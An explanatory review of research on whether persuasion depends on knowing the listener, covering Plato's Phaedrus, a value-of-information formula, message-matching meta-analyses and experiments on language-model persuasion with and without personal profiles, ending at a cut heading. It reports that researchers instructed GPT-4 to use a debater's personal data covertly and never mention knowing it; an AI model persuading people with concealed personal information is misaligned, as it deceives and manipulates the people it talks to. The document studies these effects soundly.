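# Does effective persuasion require an accurate model of the person being persuaded?

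## What a persuader can know about a person, and how to measure what the knowledge is worth

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people think, want or do by communicating with them, without force or payment. People who persuade for a living, such as trial lawyers and advertisers, have long faced the question of how much they must understand about the person they address. One answer is that they need an accurate picture of that person's beliefs and motives. Another is that a good argument works on most people, and knowing the individual adds little. The question matters more in practice now that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue fluently with millions of people, with or without personal data about them.

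Experiments on personalized persuasion have so far had mixed results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites evidence that messages fitted to a reader's personality or values can beat generic ones, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had demographic facts about its opponent, but it also cites other large studies that found little gain from personal data over a strong generic prompt. A generic argument is one the persuader picks because it works on people on average, without information about the individual listener. Personalization means using such information to choose or word an argument. The persuasive effect is the average difference in opinion, in percentage points (pp) on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who met the persuader and a control group who did not.

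### The claim in Plato's *Phaedrus*

The belief that persuasion requires knowledge of the person goes back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1*, 1914). In the dialogue, Socrates and Phaedrus discuss the devices that rhetoric teachers of their day taught, such as the pitiful appeal, the covert allusion and the closing summary. Socrates compares a speaker who has only these devices to a man who calls himself a physician and knows which drugs warm the body, cool it or make it vomit, but not whom to give them to, when, or how much.

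Socrates argues that a real art of speaking would need more. The speaker must first describe the soul and find out whether it is of one kind or many, then work out how each kind acts and what acts on it. He must also classify speeches, match each class to a kind of soul, and explain why a speech that persuades one kind leaves another unmoved. Even this is only theory until he can recognize which kind of soul the man in front of him has and judge when to speak and when to keep silent.

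The dialogue also gives the opposite view of Tisias, another teacher of rhetoric, who holds that a speaker need only consider what is probable, meaning what most people think. In his example, a weak but brave man is in court for beating and robbing a strong coward, and should ask how a little man like him could have attacked such a big one. This argument is generic in the modern sense because it requires no knowledge of any particular juror. Socrates replies that a speaker who ignores his hearers' characters will never fully master the art of speaking.

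That reply leaves open how much an ordinary speaker loses by not knowing souls, even if the perfect speaker knows them. Phaedrus has already remarked that the textbook devices have great force in large assemblies, and Socrates agreed but then pointed out gaps in them. Elsewhere Socrates goes further and claims that a student who cannot recognize the types in real life gets no benefit from his lessons. The passage therefore mixes a claim about what makes a speaker perfect with a claim about what makes a speaker effective.

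### Five levels of knowledge

"Knowing the listener" can mean very different things. Suppose a campaigner wants to win over Ruth, a villager who opposes a wind farm on the hill above her house. The campaigner might have any of the following.

1. Knowledge of what moves people on average. Earlier trials have shown that an argument about cheaper electricity shifts more opinions than an argument about the climate. The campaigner knows nothing about Ruth.
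2. A profile, meaning facts about her from before any contact. Ruth is 61, votes conservative, goes to church and scores high on a personality test for conscientiousness.
3. Her stated reasons. Ruth has told him, in her own words, that turbines kill birds.
4. Inferred hidden beliefs and motives. Ruth is angry that the council never consulted the village. She has not told him so, but he works it out from the way she keeps coming back to one council meeting.
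5. A model of Ruth good enough to plan several moves ahead. The campaigner can predict that she will wave away any figures about birds until someone admits that the council behaved badly, that she will then ask who decides next time, and that the offer of a village vote will count for much more at that point than it would have at the start.

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to understand other people's behavior through their beliefs and desires. Planning theory of mind is the use of that understanding to plan what to ask and say to change those beliefs and desires. An individual model represents one person's beliefs and motives and predicts how that person will respond to different arguments. A model of Ruth begins with inferences about what she has left unsaid and is complete only when it supports a plan. When people say that a persuader must "understand" someone,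 they usually mean having such a model. A file of demographic facts is much less informative, although public worry about targeted advertising has mostly concerned such files.

What a persuader knows about a person is also different from how the persuader uses it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) adopts an older definition of tailoring as "any of a number of methods for creating communications individualized for their receivers", along with its division into three strategies. A message can signal that its sender wrote it for this reader, which may win attention. It can give readers information about themselves. Or it can match its content to where the reader stands on whatever drives the target behavior. A letter that opens with Ruth's name and village uses only the first strategy if the argument that follows is the same one everybody got. Two experiments can therefore give a persuader identical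 profiles but test different uses of them, and *Personalized to Persuade* suggests that such differences may explain some of the conflicting results.

### What a conversation adds

A leaflet writer has to make every choice before the reader opens the leaflet. Plato saw this as the weakness of writing in general. Socrates complains that written words "always say only one and the same thing" when someone questions them, and that the writer cannot choose who reads them. In a conversation, the campaigner can hear Ruth's objections and questions and notice what she skips over. He can get from average knowledge to her stated reasons by asking for them. How much he can then learn about her hidden motives depends on his skill and on how freely she talks.

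This complicates any test of what personal data are worth. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns. In one form of personalization, the model's instructions included the participant's initial rating of the issue and written reasons for it. In the comparison condition, the model started without this information but could still respond to everything participants typed. The difference between the conditions therefore measures how much it helps to have the reasons beforehand, beyond what the conversation reveals, rather than how much it helps to know a person's reasons compared with knowing nothing.

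Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversation with a 200-word persuasive message that participants read. Conversation moved opinions 2.94 pp (41%) more with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.60 pp (52%) more with its GPT-4.5. The persuasive conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns, which left room for far more facts than 200 words can hold. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of what the model learned about the person from the effect of more material and more attention.

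### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with the same basic design. In the first study of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, chosen at random, and rated the same position again.

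Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including traits that nobody measured, so any later difference in opinion must come from the persuader or from chance. The rating beforehand lets the analyst adjust for where each person started, which makes the estimate more precise. The study needs a control group because people's answers also change for reasons unrelated to persuasion. People reconsider, read the question differently, or guess what the researcher wants. If the average rating rises from 50 to 60 among people who met the persuader and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 8 points.

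Some studies measure attitudes on other scales and convert the results to percentage points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports effects of about 0.05 to 0.08 of a unit on its attitude scale, or 2.5 to 4 percentage points, a conversion that treats the scale as two units long. Such conversions are worth checking when comparing studies, because a point on a coarse questionnaire may not mean the same as a point on a slider.

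In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI beat randomly chosen laypeople by an average of 8.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 9.7. The interval expresses the uncertainty from estimating that average from a sample. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average difference. The interval concerns only the average, so it does not mean that most participants moved 6.7 to 9.7 points more than they would have with a layperson.

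An average effect does not show how much any one person moved. An average of 8 percentage points could mean that everyone moved by 8, that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest stayed put, or that half moved 26 points toward the persuader and half moved 10 points away. Comparing one participant's ratings before and after the conversation does not show the effect on that person either, because nobody can observe the rating the same person would have given at the same moment without the conversation. Researchers can compare average effects for older and younger people, or for people on the left and right, but these are still averages of groups.

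Results also depend on what the experimenter measures and when. In the charity-appeal studies that *Sensed but Not Told* describes, changing an agent's emotional language and apparent personality altered trust and empathy but did not consistently alter donations. A persuader who seems understanding may therefore get good ratings and change very little else. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, less than half of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

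### A formula for the value of knowing the listener

With averages as the raw material, one can still put a number on what it is worth to know the listener. Compare the best a persuader can do with the knowledge to the best the same persuader can do without it:

V = E_I[ max_m E( τ(m, X) | I ) ] − max_m E[ τ(m, X) ]

Here X is a person drawn at random from the audience, and m is a message the persuader could send. τ (tau) is the effect of a message, so τ(m, X) is how far m moves X compared with no message. I is what the persuader knows about X before choosing a message. E means an average, and max_m means choosing the message that makes what follows as large as possible.

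The last term, max_m E[τ(m, X)], is the generic case. The persuader averages each message's effect over the whole audience and sends everyone the message with the highest average. In the first term, the persuader knows I, averages each message's effect over people who share that information, and sends them the message with the highest average. The outer average, E_I, is over everything the persuader might learn. V is the difference between the two terms, in percentage points.

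Decision theorists call this the value of information, and the same quantity arises wherever one choice has to serve many people. *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care* (Basu and Meltzer, 2007) brought the idea to medicine. *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* describes it as the benefit patients forgo when a decision is based on the best expected outcome for the population instead of the individual patient.

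A small invented example makes it concrete. An audience contains two types of people, and the persuader has two messages, with these effects in points:

| | Type A (60% of people) | Type B (40% of people) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 10 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Message 2 | 7 | 9 | 7.8 |

Without knowledge of types, the persuader should send message 1 to everyone, for an average effect of 8.4. With perfect knowledge, type A gets message 1 and type B gets message 2, and the average rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. So V, the value of perfect knowledge of types, is 1.2 points, and the persuader can get seven eighths of the 9.6 without that knowledge.

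Real profiles contain errors. If a profile identifies each type correctly 80% of the time, people of type A gain 9.4 on average, people of type B gain 8.4, and the whole audience gains 9.0, so the profile is worth half as much as perfect knowledge. The average effect is 6.6 + 3q, where q is the profile's accuracy, and at q = 0.6 this equals the generic 8.4. Below 60% accuracy, a persuader who trusts the profile does worse than one who ignores it. V never falls below zero, since a persuader who knows how inaccurate the profile is can ignore it, but people who have bought data do not always know how accurate it is.

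An easier way to serve both types is to give everyone both arguments. If each person responds to the argument that suits them and the other has no effect, the average effect is 9.6, the same as with perfect knowledge, even though the persuader has learned nothing about anyone. If the unsuitable argument lowers the effect by a point, because it bores people or gives them something to object to, the average is 8.6, which is still better than message 1 alone but worse than the 80% profile. A poster has room for only one argument, but a nine-minute conversation has room for dozens, which is one reason a persuader with many facts to hand might manage without knowing much about the listener.

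In a conversation, m has to stand for a whole plan, including what to ask and how to respond to each answer. A persuader could follow the plan "ask for their reasons, then answer those" with everybody, so its effect belongs in the generic term even though every listener hears something different. V measures only the worth of information that the persuader has before the plan begins. Research on chatbots often fails to separate that information from what the chatbot learns during the conversation.

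### Why people can differ and V still be zero

V is zero whenever the same message is best for everyone, however much people differ in other ways. If message 2 in the example moved type B by 5 points instead of 9, message 1 would be better for each type. The types would still respond very differently to both messages, but the persuader would gain nothing by telling them apart.

Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, make the same point with two hypothetical tests of marketing texts. In both, customers' responses to the two texts vary with income. In the first test, sending everyone the text that does better on average brings average spending of 26.5, and choosing each customer's text by income raises it to 26.9. In the second, both approaches bring 31.5, because one text does so much better that practically no customer would have spent more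 after receiving the other.

Their general model covers two messages whose effects vary from person to person along a bell curve. Let d be the gap between the two messages' average effects, σ (sigma) the spread of individual responses to each message, and ρ (rho) the correlation between a person's response to one message and the same person's response to the other. With k = σ√(2(1 − ρ)), the gain from sending each person the better message is

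gain = k·φ(d/k) − d·[1 − Φ(d/k)]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. The gain grows as people vary more, and shrinks as one message pulls ahead of the other on average. It also shrinks as ρ rises, a factor that Shchetkina and Berman believe earlier research had overlooked. Take two messages with equal averages and a spread of 10 points. If a person's responses to the two are unrelated, perfect matching gains about 5.6 points. If they correlate at 0.9, it gains about 1.8. Persuasion may well resemble the high-correlation case, if the people whom one good argument moves are mostly the people whom another would have moved.

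Shchetkina and Berman then tested the model on two large field experiments that used 22 and 19 different nudges to encourage people to get a flu vaccine. Personalization improved on the best single nudge by 4% in one experiment and 18% in the other. They attribute the larger gain mostly to a greater spread of responses, and that spread largely to richer information about each person. Better data can therefore raise V, and so can a more varied set of messages. They also cite marketing research in which targeting did between 31% worse and 15% better than the best uniform policy, depending on the data used.

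To measure V, an experimenter has to compare tailored messages with the best generic message. A common design instead compares messages that fit their recipients with messages that don't, which exaggerates V. In the example above, perfect matching gives 9.6 and perfect mismatching gives 6.6, a difference of 3 points, but the knowledge is worth only 1.2. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* used all the necessary conditions: a control group, messages GPT-4 tailored to the wrong attributes, messages it tailored to the right ones, and a best message with no tailoring. MIT News reports a similar benchmark in research on political ads by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, who compared targeted ads with the ad that was most persuasive across the whole population. In that research, targeting on several attributes at once, such as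 ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than targeting on one.

Even with the right benchmark, V is hard to estimate because it is small compared with the effect of persuasion itself. Uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants, so establishing a gain of 1.2 points as firmly as an effect of 8.4, seven times as large, takes 49 times as many people. A study with a few hundred participants that finds no benefit from personalization may have been too small to detect one. If a study finds a large benefit, the reason may be that its generic message was weak.

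### The skeptical argument about language models

A version of the old claim about speakers and souls appears in the debate about AI. Some people argue that a persuader needs an individual model of each person it wants to influence. They say that language models merely predict text and have no world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world works that would support prediction and planning, so they have no model of any person either. They conclude that language models cannot be dangerous persuaders, however fluent they are.

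The first premise can be examined without settling the difficult question of whether language models lack such representations. The premise requires the generic term in the formula, max_m E[τ(m, X)], to be close to zero, so that nearly all of a persuader's power comes from V. An experimenter can test this with a persuader who has no personal data.

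## Written appeals matched and mismatched to the reader's profile

Written messages are the easiest way to test this, because an experimenter can give the writer a correct profile of the reader, a false one or none. Psychologists did this kind of work decades before language models could write, and found that messages fitted to their readers were, on average, more persuasive.

### What a fitted message has to beat

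Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, pooled 702 experiments (206,482 participants) that tried to fit a message to a motive, such as a goal, need or value. For example, people who want to make useful contacts respond better to a call for volunteers that mentions networking, while people with altruistic goals respond better to one about the benefits to society. The review covers studies up to December 2018, so no modern chatbot wrote any of the messages.

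Matched messages were more persuasive on average than the messages they were compared with, with an effect of r = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22). Here r is the correlation between which message people received and how far it persuaded them, measured by their attitudes, intentions or behavior. This is a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between the two groups. If responses follow a bell curve, the average reader of a matched message ends up more favorable than about 66% of the people who read the other one. Earlier reviews of messages matched to age, risk perceptions or health beliefs had mostly found averages below r = 0.10.

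How much knowing the reader contributes to this gap depends on the message used for comparison. Suppose a campaigner writes to Ruth, the conservative villager who opposes the wind farm, and presents the turbines as a way to protect the countryside she grew up in. An experimenter could compare that letter with one that celebrates the wind farm as a defeat for conservatives, which would annoy her, with one about careers for young engineers, which would not interest her, or with the letter sent to every household about cheaper electricity. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues sorted the comparison messages along these lines.

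| What the fitted message competed with | Advantage of the fitted message (r) |
|---|---|
| A message that conflicts with the reader's motives | 0.30 |
| A mismatched message that the reviewers could not classify further | 0.28 |
| A message unrelated to the reader's motives | 0.19 |
| One generic message for everybody | 0.17 |
| A mixed message with something for each type of reader | 0.17 |
| A message with a weaker fit | 0.16 |

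A matched message has an advantage of about 0.63 standard deviations over a conflicting message and 0.35 over a generic one. Knowledge of the reader therefore looks nearly twice as valuable when the baseline is a conflicting message as when it is a generic one. The figures come from different experiments, which may differ in other ways, and the reviewers treat the pattern as preliminary.

Even 0.17 probably overstates the value of knowing the listener, because the generic texts may not have been the best available. Fitted messages beat mixed ones by as much as they beat generic ones, which counts somewhat against the idea that a persuader can simply give everyone all the arguments.

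Some of the matching in these experiments also required no knowledge of any individual. People mostly eat chocolate for pleasure, for example, so an advertisement for it does better if it talks about taste. In other experiments, researchers first put participants in a frame of mind, such as thinking about their ties to other people, and then sent a message to suit it. The average advantage of matching was r = 0.22 when the message matched the product or the situation and 0.17 when it matched the person, which is the kind of matching a profile is used for. The advantage was also 0.17 when researchers measured a motive directly, usually with a questionnaire, and 0.14 when they inferred it from something like nationality, though the difference between those two could be chance.

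The effects also vary widely around the average. For most outcomes, the reviewers would expect a new experiment to find an effect anywhere from r = −0.20 or lower to above 0.50. They estimate that about half of all matching effects are 0.20 or larger, and that about one in ten is −0.20 or lower, meaning the matched message did clearly worse than the message it was compared with.

### What a conflict costs

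If matched messages show their largest advantage over conflicting ones, it may be because conflicting messages reduce persuasion. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) tested this in two experiments that included a neutral message for comparison.

In one study, 689 American adults first answered a questionnaire about six motives for volunteering, such as career, friends and learning. They then read about a visit to a recycling plant that was looking for volunteers. Every version of the story was favorable overall but mentioned some drawbacks. In six versions the drawbacks threatened one of the motives. For instance, the stigma of working with waste is a threat to people who volunteer for social reasons. The neutral version mentioned vague drawbacks, such as most days being less pleasant than the tour. Attitudes toward volunteering at the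 plant averaged 5.52 on a seven-point scale after the neutral version, 4.67 when the drawback threatened one of the reader's less important motives, and 4.23 when it threatened an important one. Both threatened groups also reported more negative emotions than readers of the neutral version.

This experiment had no version that fitted the reader especially well, so it could measure only how much a conflict weakened the appeal. The other experiment had matched, mismatched and neutral versions. The researchers showed 1,101 American adults, spread evenly across the political spectrum, one advertisement each for an invented charity that wanted to reduce crime and improve relations between police and residents. The liberal version promised services such as education for people with criminal records, the conservative version promised neighborhood watch groups, and the neutral version promised meetings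 with community leaders. Each version also described the charity's goals in openly political terms.

For moderate liberals, who scored 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly liberal) to 7 (strongly conservative), the statistical model predicted that the liberal advertisement would improve attitudes toward the charity by 0.07 standard deviations compared with the neutral one, and that the conservative advertisement would worsen them by 1.05. Because the predicted loss is fifteen times the gain, a charity guessing which version such a reader would like would have to be right more than about 94% of the time to do better than sending the neutral one.

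Only strong partisans responded significantly better to their own side's advertisement than to both of the others. For most of the spectrum, the neutral advertisement did best or about as well as the matched one. The mismatched advertisement had a negative effect across almost the whole spectrum, and it also made readers more inclined to work against the charity, for example by talking a friend out of volunteering. V in the formula was therefore close to zero for most of these readers. Without the neutral version, the researchers would have seen liberals prefer the liberal text and conservatives the conservative one, and could easily have credited this to a good match.

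Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues designed these texts to provoke a conflict, which is easy to do in American politics. They expect smaller losses when a message appeals to a value that the reader holds weakly but does not reject. In some research that recasts political arguments in moral terms, messages that appealed to the supposedly wrong values did as well as neutral ones. A letter to Ruth about engineering careers would not persuade her, but it would not turn her against the campaigner either.

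### Language models write to a profile

Before language models, messages tailored to each reader were expensive because someone had to write every version. ChatGPT made them nearly free, and in 2024 three research groups published tests of how well they worked. The language models used in those tests are now several generations old.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Sandra Matz and colleagues ran seven small experiments with a total of 1,788 participants. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for consumer products and appeals for climate action to suit readers' personality traits, political ideology or moral values, often from a single short instruction that named the trait. These messages influenced readers more than messages that were not personalized. The 2022 meta-analysis excluded Matz's earlier experiment on personalized Facebook advertisements, partly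 because its groups were so unequal in size that the reviewers doubted the randomization.

Almog Simchon and colleagues, in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, found in two studies that political advertisements worked better when they suited the reader's personality. Two further studies showed that software could write and check such advertisements in bulk. The researchers warned of a "manipulation machine" that would need no human input.

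The largest of the three tests, by contrast, found no sign that fitting messages to the reader helped. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, whose microtargeting study had all the conditions needed to measure V, asked 8,587 people about themselves and gave their demographic and political answers to GPT-4, which wrote each reader a message on the spot arguing for a position on one of four political issues. GPT-4 was persuasive, raising support by as much as 12 pp on some issues. But messages fitted to the reader moved opinion by 4.83 pp on average, compared with 6.20 pp for messages without targeting. A gap of that size can easily arise by chance (p = 0.226), so the result does not show that fitting a message makes it less persuasive. Varying the kind and number of facts about the reader did not change these findings.

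Jacob Teeny and Matz disputed the conclusion in the journal that published it, and Hackenburg and Margetts replied. Part of the disagreement may come from which outcomes are measured, because readers can find a message more convincing when it sounds like them without changing their minds any more than they otherwise would.

Later work has not settled the matter. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements that a language model and human experts wrote for people high in openness or neuroticism, two of the five traits in the standard personality questionnaire. The 400 participants were about equally likely to prefer either version (51.1% chose the model's). In a second experiment, with 800 participants, the advertisements used general principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or to what most people do, and 59.1% of choices went to the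 model's version. This fits the view that models are strongest at arguments that work on everybody. But the second set of advertisements differed in other ways too, and neither experiment compared an advertisement matched to personality with a generic one from the same writer.

Direct comparisons of how well language models and people persuade have rarely involved profiles. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers the seven studies that met its strict criteria in a literature search up to May 2025, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. Models and humans were about equally persuasive overall. Only one of the 12 estimates involved personalization, and it came from a live debate.

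### Donation appeals with a right, a wrong or no profile

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested written messages using both correct and false profiles of the reader. Participants read six Twitter-style posts, each asking for donations to a different American cancer research charity. They could keep a $0.10 bonus or divide it among the charities, and the researchers passed the donations on. Participants also rated how persuasive they found each post and could mark it "Like", "Neutral" or "Dislike".

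Half of the posts came from GPT-4.5 and half from human writers. From each source, one post was generic, one was tailored to the participant's profile and one was tailored to a false profile. The profile consisted of age (three bands), sex, politics (left or right) and religion (religious or not), giving 24 possible combinations. GPT-4.5 received the same request each time, with a limit of 280 characters. For tailored posts, it also received a short description of the audience, such as young, female, religious and left-wing.

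The false profile was wrong about every trait, so an older, right-leaning, religious man saw posts written for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion. Middle-aged people have no opposite, so they were assigned "old" or "young" at random. Real databases are seldom this wrong, and a file on Ruth is more likely to have her age wrong than to describe her complete opposite. The experiments therefore show the effect of the worst errors, and smaller errors presumably have less effect.

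The first study had 658 participants, and the human writers were students and researchers trained in the behavioral sciences. Fitted posts did not receive significantly more in donations than generic ones. Posts for the wrong profile received less, although this difference was less certain in an analysis that accounted for the fixed budget. Participants rated GPT-4.5's misdirected posts as less persuasive than its generic and correctly fitted posts, and also liked them less. The profile made no significant difference to how persuasive they found the human writers' posts.

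For the second study, with 642 participants, Caffier and colleagues tried to give the human writers a better chance. They recruited 164 ordinary Americans, asked them to write fitted posts only for people like themselves, and promised $10 to the writers of the ten most successful posts. They kept the same GPT-4.5 posts.

| Second study | Correct profile | No profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
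| Share of the bonus donated per post, all writers | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness of human posts (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

In the second study, people gave more to fitted posts than to generic ones, and the difference was statistically significant. Misdirected posts, written for a false profile, raised about as much as generic ones (11.0% of the bonus against 11.1%). Yet readers again rated GPT-4.5's misdirected posts as less persuasive than its generic ones, by 0.39 points, and a correct profile did not improve its ratings. Readers may therefore give as much after a post they find less persuasive. Caffier and colleagues conclude that misdirected posts did worse than generic ones in both studies, which is true of the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts but not of the donations in the second study.

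A correct profile raised donations in the second study but not in the first. Caffier and colleagues suggest this is because people write better for readers like themselves than for a string of unfamiliar groups. That could explain a gain for the human posts but not for GPT-4.5's, which had not changed, and the analysis found no significant difference between human and machine writers in how much the profile mattered. Chance may explain part of the change, since the effects in both studies were small.

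Who wrote the post also mattered. GPT-4.5's posts drew 13.3% of the bonus each and the human posts 10.5%, a gap about as large as the one between fitted and generic posts. GPT-4.5's advantage was enough to make up for a profile with every entry wrong, since its posts for the wrong reader scored 4.55 for persuasiveness and the human posts for the right reader scored 4.53.

The sums of money were tiny. In the second study, a correct profile raised donations by 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a cent per post. The researchers had given participants the money, and participants gave away 71% of it on average. Someone deciding whether to give $50 of their own might look harder at the argument, or might ignore the post.

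The design has other limits. Participants had one small budget for all six posts, so giving more to one charity usually meant giving less to the others. The donations therefore show how people divided their money more than how much the posts made them give. The studies also had no control group that saw no appeal, so they cannot show how persuasive any post was. Finally, participants saw all six posts on one page, where a post for a young left-wing woman would look odder beside one for an older religious man than it would alone in a feed. This could have made the penalty for a wrong profile larger than it would be in ordinary use.

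The profiles were also crude. A devout woman of 36 and a mildly religious woman of 53 were in the same group if both leaned left, and they got posts from the same small set. The four facts included nothing about cancer, such as whether the reader had lost a parent to it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what GPT-4.5 could have done with a richer profile, and none about what it could have done with a person's own reasons for giving.

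### When to leave the reader out of it

Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to use generic appeals whenever they doubt their data. Their second study alone would justify tailoring appeals even with unreliable data. If a fitted post does 2.6 points better than a generic one and a misdirected post only 0.1 points worse, a fundraiser comes out ahead even with a profile that is right one time in twenty. The charity with the police program needed a profile that was right about 94% of the time to come out ahead with moderate liberals.

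When the guess about the reader is wrong, a cancer charity's post still asks for something most people approve of, but a political advertisement in the other party's colors gives the reader a reason to object. Personalization is therefore most dangerous on the contested subjects where a persuader would most like to use it. A correctly matched political message did almost no better with moderate liberals than a neutral one, and Hackenburg and Margetts also found no gain from fitting messages on political issues to the reader.

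For a writer with an uncertain profile and a divisive subject, then, saying nothing about the reader is usually safer, though not always best. Strong partisans did respond better to their own side's advertisement, and the older experiments suggest that matching an appeal to a measured motive helps somewhat. A writer can also use a profile more cautiously, to decide what to leave out. If the campaigner knows only that Ruth votes conservative, he can drop the sentence that mocks conservatives and send her the same letter about electricity bills as everybody else. He gives up whatever a perfect letter would have gained, but he avoids the much larger loss from a wrong one, which he would have no chance to notice or repair.

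## Live conversations in which the AI is given the person's profile

In a live exchange, a wrong guess about the listener may waste only one turn, so a profile might be more useful there than in a fixed written message. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the experiment that people cite most often as evidence for this (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025).

### Ten-minute debates against a person or GPT-4

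The participants were 900 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The software then matched them with an opponent for a typed debate on one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and randomly assigned them to argue for or against it. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before they knew their side, debated for ten minutes in three rounds, and then rated it again.

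The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and either saw the six facts or did not, giving four conditions of 150 debates each. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an early draft of the article, includes the full text of GPT-4's short instructions. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences per round. When it had the profile, it was told to "astutely use this information to craft arguments" and never to mention that it knew any of it. The prompt marked political orientation as important.

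Every participant debated, so the experiment had no control group in the sense used so far. The results are comparisons with people who debated a human without a profile. In the early draft, which covered 820 participants, those people moved 0.22 points away from their opponent on average. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people partly persuaded themselves, because they had to argue for their own side before seeing the opponent's case. Only the people who debated GPT-4 with the profile moved toward their opponent on average, by 0.14 points, or 3.5 pp if the five-point scale counts as four units long.

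### What "81.2% higher odds" means

In the best-known result, GPT-4 with the profile had 81.2% higher odds of winning more agreement than a human without one. An 81.2% increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. If 30 people in 100 end up agreeing with their opponent, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives about 0.78, which is a probability of 0.78 / (1 + 0.78), or about 44%. So about 14 more people in every hundred would agree. If the probability itself had risen by 81.2%, it would have reached 54%.

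The number of extra people persuaded depends on the starting point, because the same increase in odds raises a 10% chance to 17% and a 50% chance to 64%. Salvi and colleagues also report that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with the profile was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, which is 1.812 / 2.812. The last column of this table applies that conversion to all four conditions.

| Opponent | Change in odds compared with a human without the profile | 95% confidence interval | Chance of being the more persuasive, leaving out ties |
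|---|---|---|---|
| Human without the profile | (baseline) | | 50% |
| Human with the profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without the profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 55% |
| GPT-4 with the profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64% |

Only the last row differs from the baseline to a statistically significant degree. In a simpler analysis, the advantage of GPT-4 with the profile was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 percentage points.

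### Which comparison isolates the profile

The 81.2% figure combines the effects of two changes, because the baseline opponent was a human without the profile. Replacing the human with GPT-4 multiplies the odds by 1.219. Giving GPT-4 the profile multiplies them by a further 1.487, and only this second factor measures the profile's effect.

Only a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the profile can soundly test whether the profile made the difference. GPT-4 beat humans when it had the profile and failed to beat them when it didn't, but the result without the profile is uncertain. Its interval reaches 77.3%, almost as high as the estimate for GPT-4 with the profile.

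The 2025 article reported a p-value of 0.04 for that test, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that this figure came from a calculation error and that the correct p-value is 0.07. The 48.7% gain in odds from the profile has an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They no longer claim that this comparison shows a benefit from personalization beyond GPT-4's general ability to persuade.

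Even after the correction, the best estimate is a sizable gain from the profile, equivalent to GPT-4 with the profile out-persuading GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time. But with 150 debates per condition, the data fit anything from slight harm to more than doubled odds, including a gain as small as the 0.43 percentage points that Hackenburg and colleagues found in their much larger British experiments. The version of GPT-4 without the profile had only a plain prompt and a few sentences to work with, so it was hardly the strongest generic persuader available.

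Salvi and colleagues still conclude that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. The estimates point that way, since the profile raised GPT-4's odds and lowered those of the human debaters, but both changes could be due to chance. The humans also had limited time to read the six facts and decide how to use them.

### Looking for the profile in the arguments

If the profile made GPT-4 more persuasive, GPT-4's arguments should have changed in some way. Salvi and colleagues used software to count pronouns and emotional words in the debates and to score features such as analytical style and ease of reading. GPT-4 wrote very differently from the humans, relying on logic and facts, while the humans told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common with the opponent. But GPT-4's writing looked almost the same with the profile as without it.

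Salvi and colleagues think the profile may have affected which issues GPT-4 raised. They give an example of how this could happen in a debate, but call the process an open question. Software that measures tone and counts pronouns would miss such a change. A campaigner who knows that Ruth votes conservative, for example, might talk about energy independence instead of the climate without changing tone or the number of pronouns. The experiment therefore did not show a clear gain from the profile or establish how GPT-4 used it.

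### How later papers cite the result

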